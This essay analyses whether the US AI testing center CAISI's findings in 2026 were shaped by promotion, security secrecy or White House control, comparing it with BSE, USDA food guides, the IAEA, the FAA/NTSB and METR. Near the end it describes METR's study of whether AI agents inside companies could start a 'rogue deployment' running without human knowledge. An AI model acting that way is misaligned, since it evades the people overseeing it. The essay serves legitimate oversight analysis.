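The best evidence that legislators use CAISI's findings is still that members of Congress cited its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek when they wanted to ban the company's products or support more testing. There is little comparable evidence for American models, partly because CAISI has published so little about them.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about the Fable and GPT-5.6 restrictions in August 2026. They argued that companies and governments might turn to Chinese models if American ones could disappear after a "black-box" government process. They asked for an unclassified explanation of the policy and called for a framework in law. MeriTalk mentions no CAISI finding in its account of the letter. The senators didn't need a test result to make their argument, because they were predicting how customers would react to losing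 access to a model, which customers would notice long before they read a benchmark.

UK AISI's public findings have a larger audience. In April 2026, when Anthropic was withholding an earlier version of Mythos as too dangerous for general release, the institute published its own evaluation within a week. According to CEPA, the institute warned that the model could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. CEPA also says that governments, companies and researchers depend on the institute's work. That is plausible, but CEPA doesn't identify a purchase or policy that would have been different without it. Anthropic had already warned about the model, so it is difficult to separate the institute's effect from the company's.

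Findings could also affect lawsuits, though this is more speculative. An injured customer could use a private vulnerability report to argue that a developer knew about a flaw, and a developer could cite a favorable test as evidence that it had been careful. A softened finding would help the developer in either case. There doesn't seem to be a public example of a court relying on a finding from either institute.

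The June dispute showed what a published finding could have contributed. The public had Anthropic's comparison of Fable with weaker models, an expert opinion that Anthropic had requested, and officials' assurances that the danger was real. A CAISI report could have shown whether weaker models produced the same exploit, on the same task, with the same amount of help. That would have let outsiders judge the factual part of the dispute. It wouldn't have settled whether export controls were wise, because officials could reasonably have worried about what else people would get Fable to do. That same month, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

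### When there is no decision to appeal

A softened finding does harm only when an honest one would have changed something. It is therefore less directly dangerous than a regulator's bad decision, but people may also be less likely to correct it.

Suppose 20 models have a serious flaw. A lenient regulator approves all 20, and courts or legislators later reverse half of the approvals, so 10 flawed models stay in use. A lenient tester hides the same 20 flaws, and nobody reviews its work. If developers, officials or buyers would have acted on 30% of the honest findings, the tester's leniency leaves 6 flawed models in use that would otherwise have been fixed or withdrawn. If they would have acted on 60%, it leaves 12, which is more than the regulator's 10.

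A promotional tester does more harm than a similarly lenient regulator if the share of its findings that people would have acted on is greater than the share of the regulator's bad decisions that survive review. Nobody has measured either share for AI. Developers seem to act on a lot of what testers tell them in private, but a promotional tester has little reason to hide flaws from the developer. Officials seem to have acted on little of what CAISI found in 2026. For now, that suggests the tester does less harm than the regulator would.

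Review of official decisions can also be poor. Brad Carson, speaking this time for Public First, a political group that supports AI safety, told Gold that the government's treatment of Fable was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless." But Anthropic had a signed, dated order to dispute, with an immediate effect on customers, and could publicly object that officials had given no detailed reasons. If CAISI drops a paragraph from a report or chooses an easier test, there is no order to dispute, and its mission doesn't require it to explain the choice.

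A finding can be hard to challenge in an American court. In 1993 the Environmental Protection Agency issued a report classifying secondhand smoke as a human carcinogen, under a law that let it study indoor air but gave it no power to regulate. Tobacco interests sued and at first won. In *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002), a federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed because the report had no direct legal consequences, even though others had relied on it.

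That outcome was good for an honest tester, since the industry couldn't use the courts to get rid of an unwelcome finding, but it would be just as useful to a tester that was lenient with the industry. Someone who thought CAISI had been too lenient with an American model would probably face the same obstacle in court, and would first have to find out that CAISI had tested the model at all.

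## Who can redirect or silence the tester

A commerce secretary can write a promotional duty into a testing body's mission, but the duty affects findings only through the usual ways superiors control an office. Superiors pick the director, who decides which projects go ahead. They set the budget, and if it is small, staff have to drop some tests. They also decide whom the director answers to and can require approval before a report comes out. Officials can use any of these powers to help an industry, but also to keep secrets or punish a company they dislike, and the staff may never learn the reason.

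The American center went through most of this in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April | The administration forces out CAISI's director, Collin Burns, after four days, and Chris Fall replaces him |
| May 5 | NIST announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, then removes the page within a week |
| June 2 | President Trump signs an order that sets up a classified test of models' hacking abilities |
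| Second week of June | News breaks that officials have told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments |
| July 17 | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| July 20 | Fall confirms that he has resigned |
| July 23 | CAISI and UK AISI publish their assessment of Kimi K3 |
| August 3 | A White House official says the voluntary testing framework is complete |
| September 1 | The nonprofit Protect Democracy sues to see the framework |
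| October 12 | News breaks of a plan to move three CAISSI officials to the White House |
| October 30 | The government refuses to release any of its 30 records on the framework |
| November 8 | News breaks that CAISSI officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office |
| November 24 | CAISSI publishes draft guidance on uplift studies |

### Two directors in one spring

Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was fighting the administration over military uses of its models. According to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*, the administration pushed him out because of those ties. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* relays a *Washington Post* report that the White House acted once it realized where he had worked. Hindustan Times reports that some officials thought the feud with Anthropic led to the decision.

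Burns would have been testing the models of his former employer and its rivals, which is a reasonable concern. But governments can handle such conflicts by keeping a person out of particular cases, and the Commerce Department presumably knew about his last job when it hired him. The promotion mandate explains the removal poorly, because under it CAISI is supposed to help American AI companies, and Anthropic is one of the most successful of them.

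Fall, his replacement, had trained as a neuroscientist, run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, and worked at the Office of Naval Research. Nothing in his background suggests that officials chose him to sell AI. The Commerce Department said he would help "ensure America leads the world in evaluating frontier AI models." That statement promotes American testing, and a country can lead the world in testing by being hard on its own companies.

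A new director could still have concluded from Burns's removal that it was risky to be seen helping Anthropic. If Fall did, it doesn't seem to have affected the center's technical judgment much. In June, while he was in charge, CAISI's researchers strongly endorsed Anthropic's safeguards, and the company later publicized the endorsement.

### The page that disappeared

NIST's May 5 announcement was offline by the following Monday, and the link later led to CAISI's general website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained why. A month later, people familiar with the matter told Hindustan Times that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished the president's executive order on testing.

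Security is a weak explanation for the deletion, because the page contained no test results and newspapers had been reporting its contents for days. Promotion is an even weaker one, because the page advertised cooperation between the government and three American companies. More likely, officials didn't want CAISI claiming a role that the coming order might give to someone else. Deleting the page did not cancel the agreements, so the companies may hardly have noticed. But CAISI's staff learned, a month before the better-known halt, that the White House could take down something they had already published.

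### The June order and the halt

The June 2 order, titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security," assigns the design of a new, secret test to the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy has a purpose, since an adversary who saw the benchmark could work out which attacks the government can't detect. She objects that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The hospitals and power companies that depend on the models won't learn the scores, though developers who take part will presumably learn their own.

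CAISI had been doing similar work for years. Some officials were upset because they thought the order told a new group to do CAISI's job, according to Hindustan Times. A White House national security memo published the same week names several security officials in its section on AI threats but leaves CAISI out.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials then told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing models and advising other agencies. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been pushing for model testing to give more weight to security, and the order was a win for both.

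The people who reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its reports wanted more attention to danger, while OpenAI, the industry's best-known company, argued for preserving CAISI's power. Someone worried about the promotion mandate would expect nearly the opposite. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, did argue for rapid deployment, but he warned about overzealous testing by any organization, and stopping CAISI's reports did not shorten the tests.

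The account comes from unnamed people, and some officials were angry with Cairncross, which gave them a motive to describe the halt as a grab for control. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was protecting Americans "while also promoting innovation." It is easy to read too much into OpenAI's position, because a company can want CAISI to be well funded and influential without wanting it to publish reports on the company's own models.

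Still, the June halt shows a limit to the partnership argument. Industry support may help a testing body get access to models, but it did not keep CAISI's reports coming out. CAISI was the industry's official point of contact, had a promotional duty, and had a leading developer lobbying for it, yet a few officials with a security argument and the authority to give it instructions were able to stop the reports.

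### What stopped and what didn't

News reports about the halt are hard to reconcile. Hindustan Times reported in June that officials had stopped CAISI's model assessments. In November, ABC News went further, reporting that the center "has stopped publishing its research." Yet two assessments came out in July, CAISI helped issue advice on AI incidents in October, and the draft uplift guidance followed in November. NIST is taking comments on the draft until February 22, which suggests that CAISI expects to keep working on it in public. During the halt, NIST also started a program that will grade models' performance in select areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

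The simplest explanation is that the halt covered assessments of particular models but not guidance. Guidance on how to run a test doesn't embarrass a developer or reveal a weakness in its product, so neither a promoter nor a security official has much reason to stop it.

The two July assessments appeared on the 17th and 23rd, probably before the halt had expired. The instruction was supposed to last while the government implemented the order, and the testing framework that the order called for is dated July 31. Someone may have made an exception. Both models were Chinese, and according to Straight Arrow, the administration was reportedly debating that month whether to restrict Chinese AI, so officials had an immediate use for the results. The instruction may also have been looser than the news stories suggested, or officials may have cleared each report separately.

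An exception for Chinese models would be the best evidence in the 2026 record that promotion or competition with China influenced what was published. A rule based only on security might not have allowed the GLM-5.2 report, given what it disclosed about exploits. But the AI Action Plan had asked CAISI to study Chinese models, and testing open-weight models doesn't require confidential access from a developer. Either reason could explain such an exception without anyone having considered sales.

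CAISI's publication dates alone don't reveal the halt, because they look like those of a small office that publishes irregularly. The center published three reports on models in the year before June 2026 and two in the seven weeks after the order. On November 8, when ABC News described the center as silent, 108 days had passed since July 23, fewer than the 140 days between its reports of December 2025 and May 2026. The evidence for the halt is what people inside the government told reporters, along with the questions that members of Congress began asking in August.

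The silence since August is harder to explain with the reason officials reportedly gave in June. If CAISI had to wait only for the framework, it could have resumed publishing once the framework was finished. Perhaps officials think the order is still not fully in effect, or have replaced the temporary instruction with a permanent one. The center had also lost its director by then and may have had nothing ready to publish.

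### An empty chair and a flat budget

Fall left after three months, and the administration didn't say why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. He had spent part of June talking with Anthropic's executives about getting its restricted models back on the market. There is no good evidence that this, the halt or anything else in particular made him leave. Publication did not stop right away, since the Kimi K3 assessment appeared three days after he confirmed his departure.

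Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over CAISI on an interim basis and was still in charge in November. NIST's leaders have said they want to speed the use of American AI around the world, so his dual role may expose the testers to promotional goals, regardless of CAISI's own mission. An acting director with another full-time job may also have less time to argue for a report that someone in the White House would rather not see. No published finding so far shows either effect.

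FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 at $10 million, the same as in each of the two years before. The budget stayed flat when the center got its promotional duty in 2025, so a cut can't explain the change in what it published. But the center's work grew a lot in that time, as more developers signed agreements and models became more capable, so the same money now covers a smaller share of what it could test.

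Two days after Fall's resignation became public, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources." He said that testing experts can earn much more at private companies and that he wanted an organization that could recruit talented people for "tours of duty." A bill before the House would double the center's budget to $20 million, and its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million.

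Short tours would bring in skills that CAISI needs, but someone who plans to look for a job at OpenAI or Google in two years may not want to write a harsh report about either. That pressure comes from the job market and would exist even if promotion were not part of the center's mission. A bigger budget could reduce it by letting the center pay people enough to stay.

### The framework nobody outside can read

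The tests called for by the June order were due by the start of August. A White House official announced that they were ready, days after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests the next day and reportedly invited OpenAI and Google too. Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the government can only invite developers to take part.

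CAISI's role is uncertain. Reuters says it has a part in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. But in July the White House had started Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, and according to NDTV it named the Commerce Department as a participant without mentioning CAISI.

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued four agencies when it didn't get a satisfactory answer. Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release products and which customers can use them, without oversight from Congress. That overstates what a voluntary test does, although a developer that remembers the June restrictions on Anthropic may not feel free to decline one.

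The White House replied that some of the tests could involve classified information. Its spokesperson also said that officials weren't "going to broadcast them to everyone" just because things were unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. The second statement is more revealing because it defends secrecy even where security rules don't require it.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that the government then declined to produce key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's October 30 letter and the list that came with it.

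| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The framework itself | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and confidential advice within government |
| A draft executive order, which the government cites on its legal authority | 7 | Confidential advice within government |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming the partners cleared for early access to a model | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

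National security is a plausible reason to withhold the details of a hacking test, but for the draft order the government cited the privacy of official advice instead. The claim of business confidentiality protects companies, because the lists of partners came from their customer lists. But public records law protects such information whatever an agency's mission, so the claim is poor evidence of a promotional motive. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds in the documents it reviewed.

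None of the 30 records appears to be a test result. The refusal is therefore about the rules of the tests, and it can't show whether officials would suppress a bad score. But it does make suppression harder to detect, because outsiders don't know whether the framework includes a commitment to publish anything.

### Closer to the president

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a story by The Information that Reuters relayed. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In the same story, a senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier, in about April. If Cairncross accepted, he was already one of CAISI's managers, at the Commerce Department's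 invitation, when he told it in June to stop publishing.

By November, two former officials had said that CAISI's staff were asked to report informally to a White House office. With a formal transfer, Congress would at least know whom to ask about a missing report. When staff belong to one office but take informal direction from another, each office can say that the other made the decision.

ABC News reports that critics fear the center's findings could be "altered or muted," while others say that being near the president could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. The second view deserves some weight, because being ignored was a real problem for CAISI. It had been left out of the June memo and Gold Eagle, and it had little influence on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models. Kratsios, one of the two officials the staff were to report to, had already asked Congress for more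 resources. But the center's budget was still $10 million a year in November, and it could become more prominent inside the government without publishing anything. Officials might give its results much more attention while everyone else sees fewer of them. A slanted result would then do more damage, because more decisions would depend on it.

In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, argued that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. If he is right, control by security officials could, without anyone softening a finding, narrow what the center tests as well as what it publishes.

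The White House also has its own promotional aim. On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the force reports to the president and his chief of staff, and its task is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence." There is no indication that CAISSI belongs to the force. But staff who answer to the White House will be working among people with that goal, even if the promotional line is deleted from CAISSI's mission. Answering to the White House also makes promotion and political control harder to separate than when the center answered only to the Commerce Department.

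### Evidence that would separate the motives

An official's stated reason for secrecy is helpful, but outsiders need a way to check it. The Pentagon's weapons testing office is a relevant example because its job is to find faults. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), the office took its annual reports off the public internet despite a legal duty to post them. A defense official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports.

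The security reason could be true, but some of the reports had been public for years, so adversaries had already had plenty of time to copy them. The defense secretary had also ordered cuts that shrank the office's staff by about 74%, officially to save money, before the department proposed a $1.5 trillion budget. Gabe Murphy, an analyst at Taxpayers for Common Sense, called the sequence suspicious. These facts don't prove that the security reason was false, but they do give people grounds to doubt it.

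For CAISSI, the three possible motives predict different patterns.

| What to look at | Promotion | Security | Politics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports that officials hold back | Those that make American models look bad | Those that would help an attacker, whatever the model's nationality | Those that embarrass the administration or help a company it is fighting |
| A favorable report on an American model | Comes out | Stays secret if the details are sensitive | Comes out if the company is in favor |
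| A report on a flaw the developer has fixed | Stays unpublished | Comes out, perhaps without the method | Depends on the company |
| Anthropic compared with its American rivals | Same treatment | Same treatment | Different treatment |

Burns's removal fits the political column. The halt could fit any column, because nobody outside knows which reports were pending when it began. The most useful documents would be the June instruction and a list of the assessments CAISI had finished or nearly finished, showing who approved or stopped each one and what they changed.

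Congress could use counts of cleared drafts to look for signs that officials favor good results, without seeing anything sensitive. Suppose CAISI had 24 finished drafts on American models, 12 favorable and 12 unfavorable, with equally sensitive details in both groups. If officials cleared 12 drafts and 9 of those were favorable, chance would be a poor explanation, because a random choice of 12 would include 9 or more favorable drafts only about 2% of the time. Security concerns wouldn't explain it well either, since the details were equally sensitive. To tell whether the remaining explanation was promotion or politics, Congress could check whether officials had protected all American companies or only those on good terms with the president.

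The people involved could also answer some of this from memory. Fall was director when the order to stop publishing arrived and when the GLM-5.2 assessment came out five weeks later, so he probably knows who allowed its publication.

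## What happened at other bodies with similar mandates

Within about a year and a half, CAISI was given its promotional duty, renegotiated its access to models and came under closer White House control, so it is hard to know from its record alone which of these changes affected its findings. Older institutions have had the same features in different combinations.

| Body | Promotion mandate | Dependence on access | Enforcement power |
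| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | Yes | High for unreleased models | None |
| Britain's agriculture ministry during the BSE crisis | Yes | Low | Yes |
| US Department of Agriculture, dietary advice | Yes | Low | Little beyond school meals |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, safety work | Yes | High | Very little |
| Federal Aviation Administration until 1996 | Yes | Moderate, because manufacturers supply much of the evidence | Yes |
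| Federal Aviation Administration since 1996 | No | Moderate | Yes |
| National Transportation Safety Board since 1975 | No | Low | None |
| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | No duty to promote airlines | High | None |
| METR, a private AI evaluator | No | High | None |
| Pollution auditors in Gujarat, India | No | High, because plants chose and paid them | None |

These cases are a biased sample. People mostly investigate an institution after a disaster or a scandal, so the list makes every arrangement look worse than it usually is. The most informative cases are those where one feature changed while the others stayed about the same.

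### British beef

Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was supposed to promote the commercial interests of farmers and the food industry while protecting consumers. In late 1986 government pathologists recognized a new, fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). For about six months the ministry's veterinary service restricted what staff could tell outsiders, partly because officials worried about exports.

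In 1989 Britain's agriculture ministry banned the use in human food of the cattle offal most likely to carry BSE, but ministers kept assuring the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, said the government's measures "fully protect the public from what is a remote and theoretical risk", and offered his young daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to humans. The human form of the disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

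A public inquiry under a senior judge, Lord Phillips, began work in January 1998, according to the BSE Inquiry's archived website, and reported in October 2000. In a passage that The Telegraph printed, Phillips called the charge that the ministry's policies had favored farmers over consumers "without foundation", because officials had been as concerned as anyone to take appropriate measures if there was a risk to health. But he also found that concern for the industry had made them particularly anxious about how the public would see that risk. By his account, the industry's interests influenced the ministry's public statements more than its actions.

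The Telegraph reports that Phillips praised John MacGregor, the minister who introduced the offal ban, for a vital safeguard but criticized him for playing down its importance to human health. Playing down even a binding rule can weaken it, because slaughterhouse workers who hear that the rule is a mere precaution have less reason to follow it carefully.

Phillips also thought the public had been misled by the time of Gummer's assurances, because ministers claimed more certainty than the science allowed. According to a commentator in The Independent, Phillips attributed this to officials weighing a remote risk against the obvious damage that admitting any doubt would do to the beef industry.

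Fear of panic could explain much of the reassurance without any promotion mandate. The health department had no duty to farmers, yet it, not the agriculture ministry, worried that the offal ban would cause a public scare. The ministry went ahead with the ban anyway, The Independent reports. Officials also sincerely believed that the danger to people was remote, and people who think a danger is tiny and panic is likely tend to reassure the public whoever they work for. A writer in the New Statesman, however, thought that consumers' interests hardly figured in the ministry's calculations. Phillips had seen far more of the evidence, so I expect most readers to trust his account more, but even he connected the ministry's anxiety to its concern for the industry.

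The ministry had legal powers over farms and slaughterhouses, so dependence on access can't explain why it reassured the public about beef. This makes BSE a useful case for isolating the effect of a promotion mandate. But in 1990 nobody could test whether beef would infect people, and the disease took years to appear, whereas CAISI can try a jailbreak a hundred times and count how often it works. CAISI officials therefore have less room than the ministry did to reassure people about the measurement, but about as much when they explain what it means.

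The reassurance was meant to maintain public confidence, but the inquiry concluded that it was a significant error and undermined that confidence, according to a summary by the Health Foundation. When the inquiry's report came out, the government told Parliament that it would look closely at how officials assess and communicate risk (Hansard, 2000).

### American dietary advice

The US Department of Agriculture first published dietary advice in 1894, PolitiFact reports. It also promotes the sale of American farm products, including some that its nutritionists think people should eat less of. The department can study foods such as cheese without anyone's permission, so if its advice favors producers, the reason isn't that it depends on them for access.

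In April 1991 the Agriculture Department withdrew a new food guide, the Eating Right Pyramid, after sending it to be printed. The pyramid had grains at its base and put meat and dairy in a narrow band near the top, next to fats and sweets. The department said that earlier focus groups had included only adults and that it would test the pyramid alongside other designs, according to Education Week's *Agriculture Department Puts Hold On ‘Eating Right’ Food Pyramid* (1991).

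Jeannine Kenney, an economist and lobbyist for the National Milk Producers Federation, believed instead that the department had shelved the pyramid after the meat and dairy industries asked to discuss how people might misinterpret it. Lobbyists have a reason to exaggerate their influence, but many other people suspected the same thing, according to *Food Lobbies and U.S. Dietary Guidance Policy* (2008). The official reason, that the guide needed testing on children, could also be partly true. Testing was sensible because children were going to see the guide, but it was odd to think of this only when the guide was ready to print.

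The department issued the Food Guide Pyramid a year and nearly $900,000 later, according to WellnessPulse, a consumer health website. Meat and dairy were still near the top, so the industries had delayed the message without changing it. The delay did limited harm because people would follow the dietary advice for a decade or more. A report on an AI model that came out a year late would describe a product that most customers had already replaced.

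Lobbying could have produced the 1991 delay without a promotion mandate. In early 1977 a Senate committee under George McGovern advised Americans to eat less meat. Cattle producers protested, and by the end of the year the committee was instead advising them to choose meats that would lower their saturated fat intake. The committee had no duty to promote beef, though some of its members needed votes in cattle states. A mandate might still have helped the lobby in 1991, because a department that works for farmers has to listen when they complain about a draft.

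The 1991 withdrawal was visible because the department had already announced the guide. *Flawed Food Pyramids*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, says the department kept the process secret when it replaced the pyramid in 2005. When industry objects before anyone has seen a draft, there is no public withdrawal for reporters to ask about. The same would be true of an AI assessment that officials dropped before announcing it.

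The comparison with AI fails in one important way. Meat producers lose money if people follow advice to eat less meat, but a finding that a jailbreak works on a model isn't advice to use less AI, and the developer can often fix the flaw. The department's advice also has more force than a CAISI report, because federal law requires school meals to follow it.

### Nuclear safety by invitation

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) resembles CAISI more closely. Under its founding statute, its job is to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and also to set safety standards. It can conduct binding inspections to check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, but most of its work on reactor safety is voluntary for governments, which choose whether to follow its standards and whether to request its safety reviews. Reports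 from its reviews of operating plants become public after 90 days unless the host country objects.

The IAEA's treatment of the 1986 Chernobyl accident helps to distinguish the effects of promotion from those of access. That August, Soviet experts told the agency in Vienna that the plant's operators had broken a series of rules. The agency's nuclear safety advisory group largely accepted this in its first report and put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992 the group revised its account, putting much more weight on the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly increase the reaction when inserted. The group also found that some of the operators' supposed violations had not been against the rules.

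The IAEA had the same promotion mandate in 1986, when its advisers' first report on Chernobyl mainly blamed the operators, and in 1992, when their second report put more blame on the reactor's design. The advisers had new evidence by 1992, because Soviet investigators had reexamined the accident and published a much more critical account. The mandate doesn't predict the first report well either. Someone trying to protect nuclear power elsewhere would have been happy to blame an unusual Soviet reactor that Western countries didn't use. Blaming the operators mainly helped the Soviet government, which controlled the evidence.

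The IAEA's 2007 review of Japan's nuclear regulator is harder to interpret. The reviewers found the regulator effectively independent, even though it sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. They suggested that Japan could make this independence clearer in law. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan decided that the regulator had to leave the ministry. The reviewers may have been tolerant because their own agency had a dual mandate. They may also have been polite to the country that had invited them, or have relied too much on the formal rules and too little on how people behaved. The episode doesn't clearly favor any of these explanations.

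CAISI has one advantage over the IAEA, which couldn't rerun the Chernobyl accident and had to rely on what its hosts told it. A tester with a copy of a model can run its own experiments, so a developer that wants to hide a weakness has to refuse access, limit it or supply a different version. But governments that join the IAEA have treaty commitments and diplomatic reputations to protect, while a company can end a voluntary agreement more easily.

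### The regulator and the accident investigators

American aviation has a regulator and a separate investigator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft, and until 1996 it had a duty to promote civil aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and has no promotional duty. It can subpoena records and inspect wreckage without a company's consent, but it can only recommend changes, not order them. Congress created the board in 1967 with ties to the Department of Transportation, then passed a law in 1974 to make it fully independent because investigators might need to criticize the department.

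The two bodies disagreed over the DC-10 airliner. In 1972 a cargo door blew off one of these planes over Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed. The crew landed safely. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require changes to the door and the floor. The head of the FAA agreed informally with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, that the company would handle the door through service bulletins to airlines rather than under an FAA order. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

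After a cargo hold fire on an American Airlines flight in 1988, the NTSB recommended fire detection and extinguishing systems for a type of hold that had neither. The FAA decided the cost outweighed the benefit. In May 1996 a fire in such a hold brought down a ValuJet flight in Florida and killed 110 people. The NTSB named the FAA's failure to require the systems among the causes. Later that year Congress removed promotion from the FAA's duties, and in 1998 the FAA required the systems.

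Both times, the investigators had got the finding right without enforcement power, but the regulator had not acted on it. American regulators without promotional duties also compare costs and benefits and reject expensive rules, so the FAA might have done the same without its duty to promote aviation, which a critic of dual mandates would say made it too considerate of manufacturers and airlines. The deaths of 110 people probably did more to change the FAA's position than the revision of its mission did.

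Later events suggest that removing the mandate wasn't enough. The FAA had lost its promotional duty about two decades before it certified Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. It had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and Boeing had not made clear to the FAA how powerful a new flight-control system was. The FAA still depended on the manufacturer's expertise after its promotion mandate ended. A testing body that loses its promotional duty but still relies on developers to explain their models could have the same problem.

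The NTSB depends on manufacturers' expertise too. It has only about 400 employees, so it asks manufacturers, airlines and unions to join its investigations as "parties" and supply specialists. Critics have long worried that a company that expects lawsuits will steer the investigation. But the NTSB writes the analysis itself, and it can investigate without a company's goodwill. In June 2024 Boeing gave reporters unreleased information about the investigation into why a panel blew off a 737 MAX. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation and said it would subpoena any records it needed. CAISI has no enforcement power, so it could hardly threaten a developer in that way.

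The NTSB has another advantage that a mission statement couldn't give an AI tester. When it starts work, the public already knows that a plane has crashed and expects an explanation, so people would ask why if it never published one. An AI tester often looks for a problem that nobody outside the company knows exists, so officials can drop the finding without the public noticing.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

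In December 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach, but United had warned only its own pilots. The FAA set up a program to collect reports of such mistakes in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting errors to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA began running the program in 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

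Pilots, controllers and mechanics report incidents to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within 10 days, although crimes and accidents don't qualify. People have sent in more than two million reports. NASA warns against using them to calculate how often something happens, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

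People trusted NASA with these reports even though it had no duty to promote airlines. Removing a pilot's name protects the pilot because there are many thousands of others, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a detailed description of a flaw would often identify the developer. NASA can also publish the most useful part of a pilot's report without the name, while a customer choosing an AI model needs to know which one has the flaw.

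Another NASA project shows that officials may protect an industry without a mandate to do so. In the early 2000s NASA contractors interviewed about 24,000 airline pilots about safety problems they had experienced. The results reportedly suggested that near collisions and some other events were at least twice as common as official figures showed. In 2007 NASA refused to give the data to the Associated Press. An official wrote that releasing it could hurt the airlines' commercial welfare and public confidence in them.

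NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, disowned that commercial reason before Congress, and the agency released an edited version of the results on December 31. NASA officials also doubted the survey's methods, which was a better reason for caution, and a National Research Council review later found real weaknesses in them. But the reason the official had given in writing was commercial. NASA's charter does mention American leadership in aeronautics, but that is a much vaguer aim than promoting airline ticket sales. Dependence on access may have played a part, since NASA wanted pilots and airlines to keep cooperating with other research.

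### Private AI evaluators

METR is a nonprofit that tests how well AI models can carry out long tasks by themselves. It has no official duty to help developers and no power over them. It takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have let it use their models for free, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Its record comes closest to showing how dependence on access affects an AI tester without a promotion mandate.

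METR's terms differ between projects. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public summary. METR understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

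The companies had fewer rights over a broader study earlier that year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

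| Term | GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | Frontier Risk Report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of the public text | OpenAI's approval required | No company approval required |
| Non-public information | Covered by the nondisclosure agreement | Each company could redact its own |
| Notice of redactions | METR described OpenAI's rights and said its conclusions had not changed | METR noted redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions |
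| Withdrawal | Not announced | A company could leave silently before approving the use of its information |

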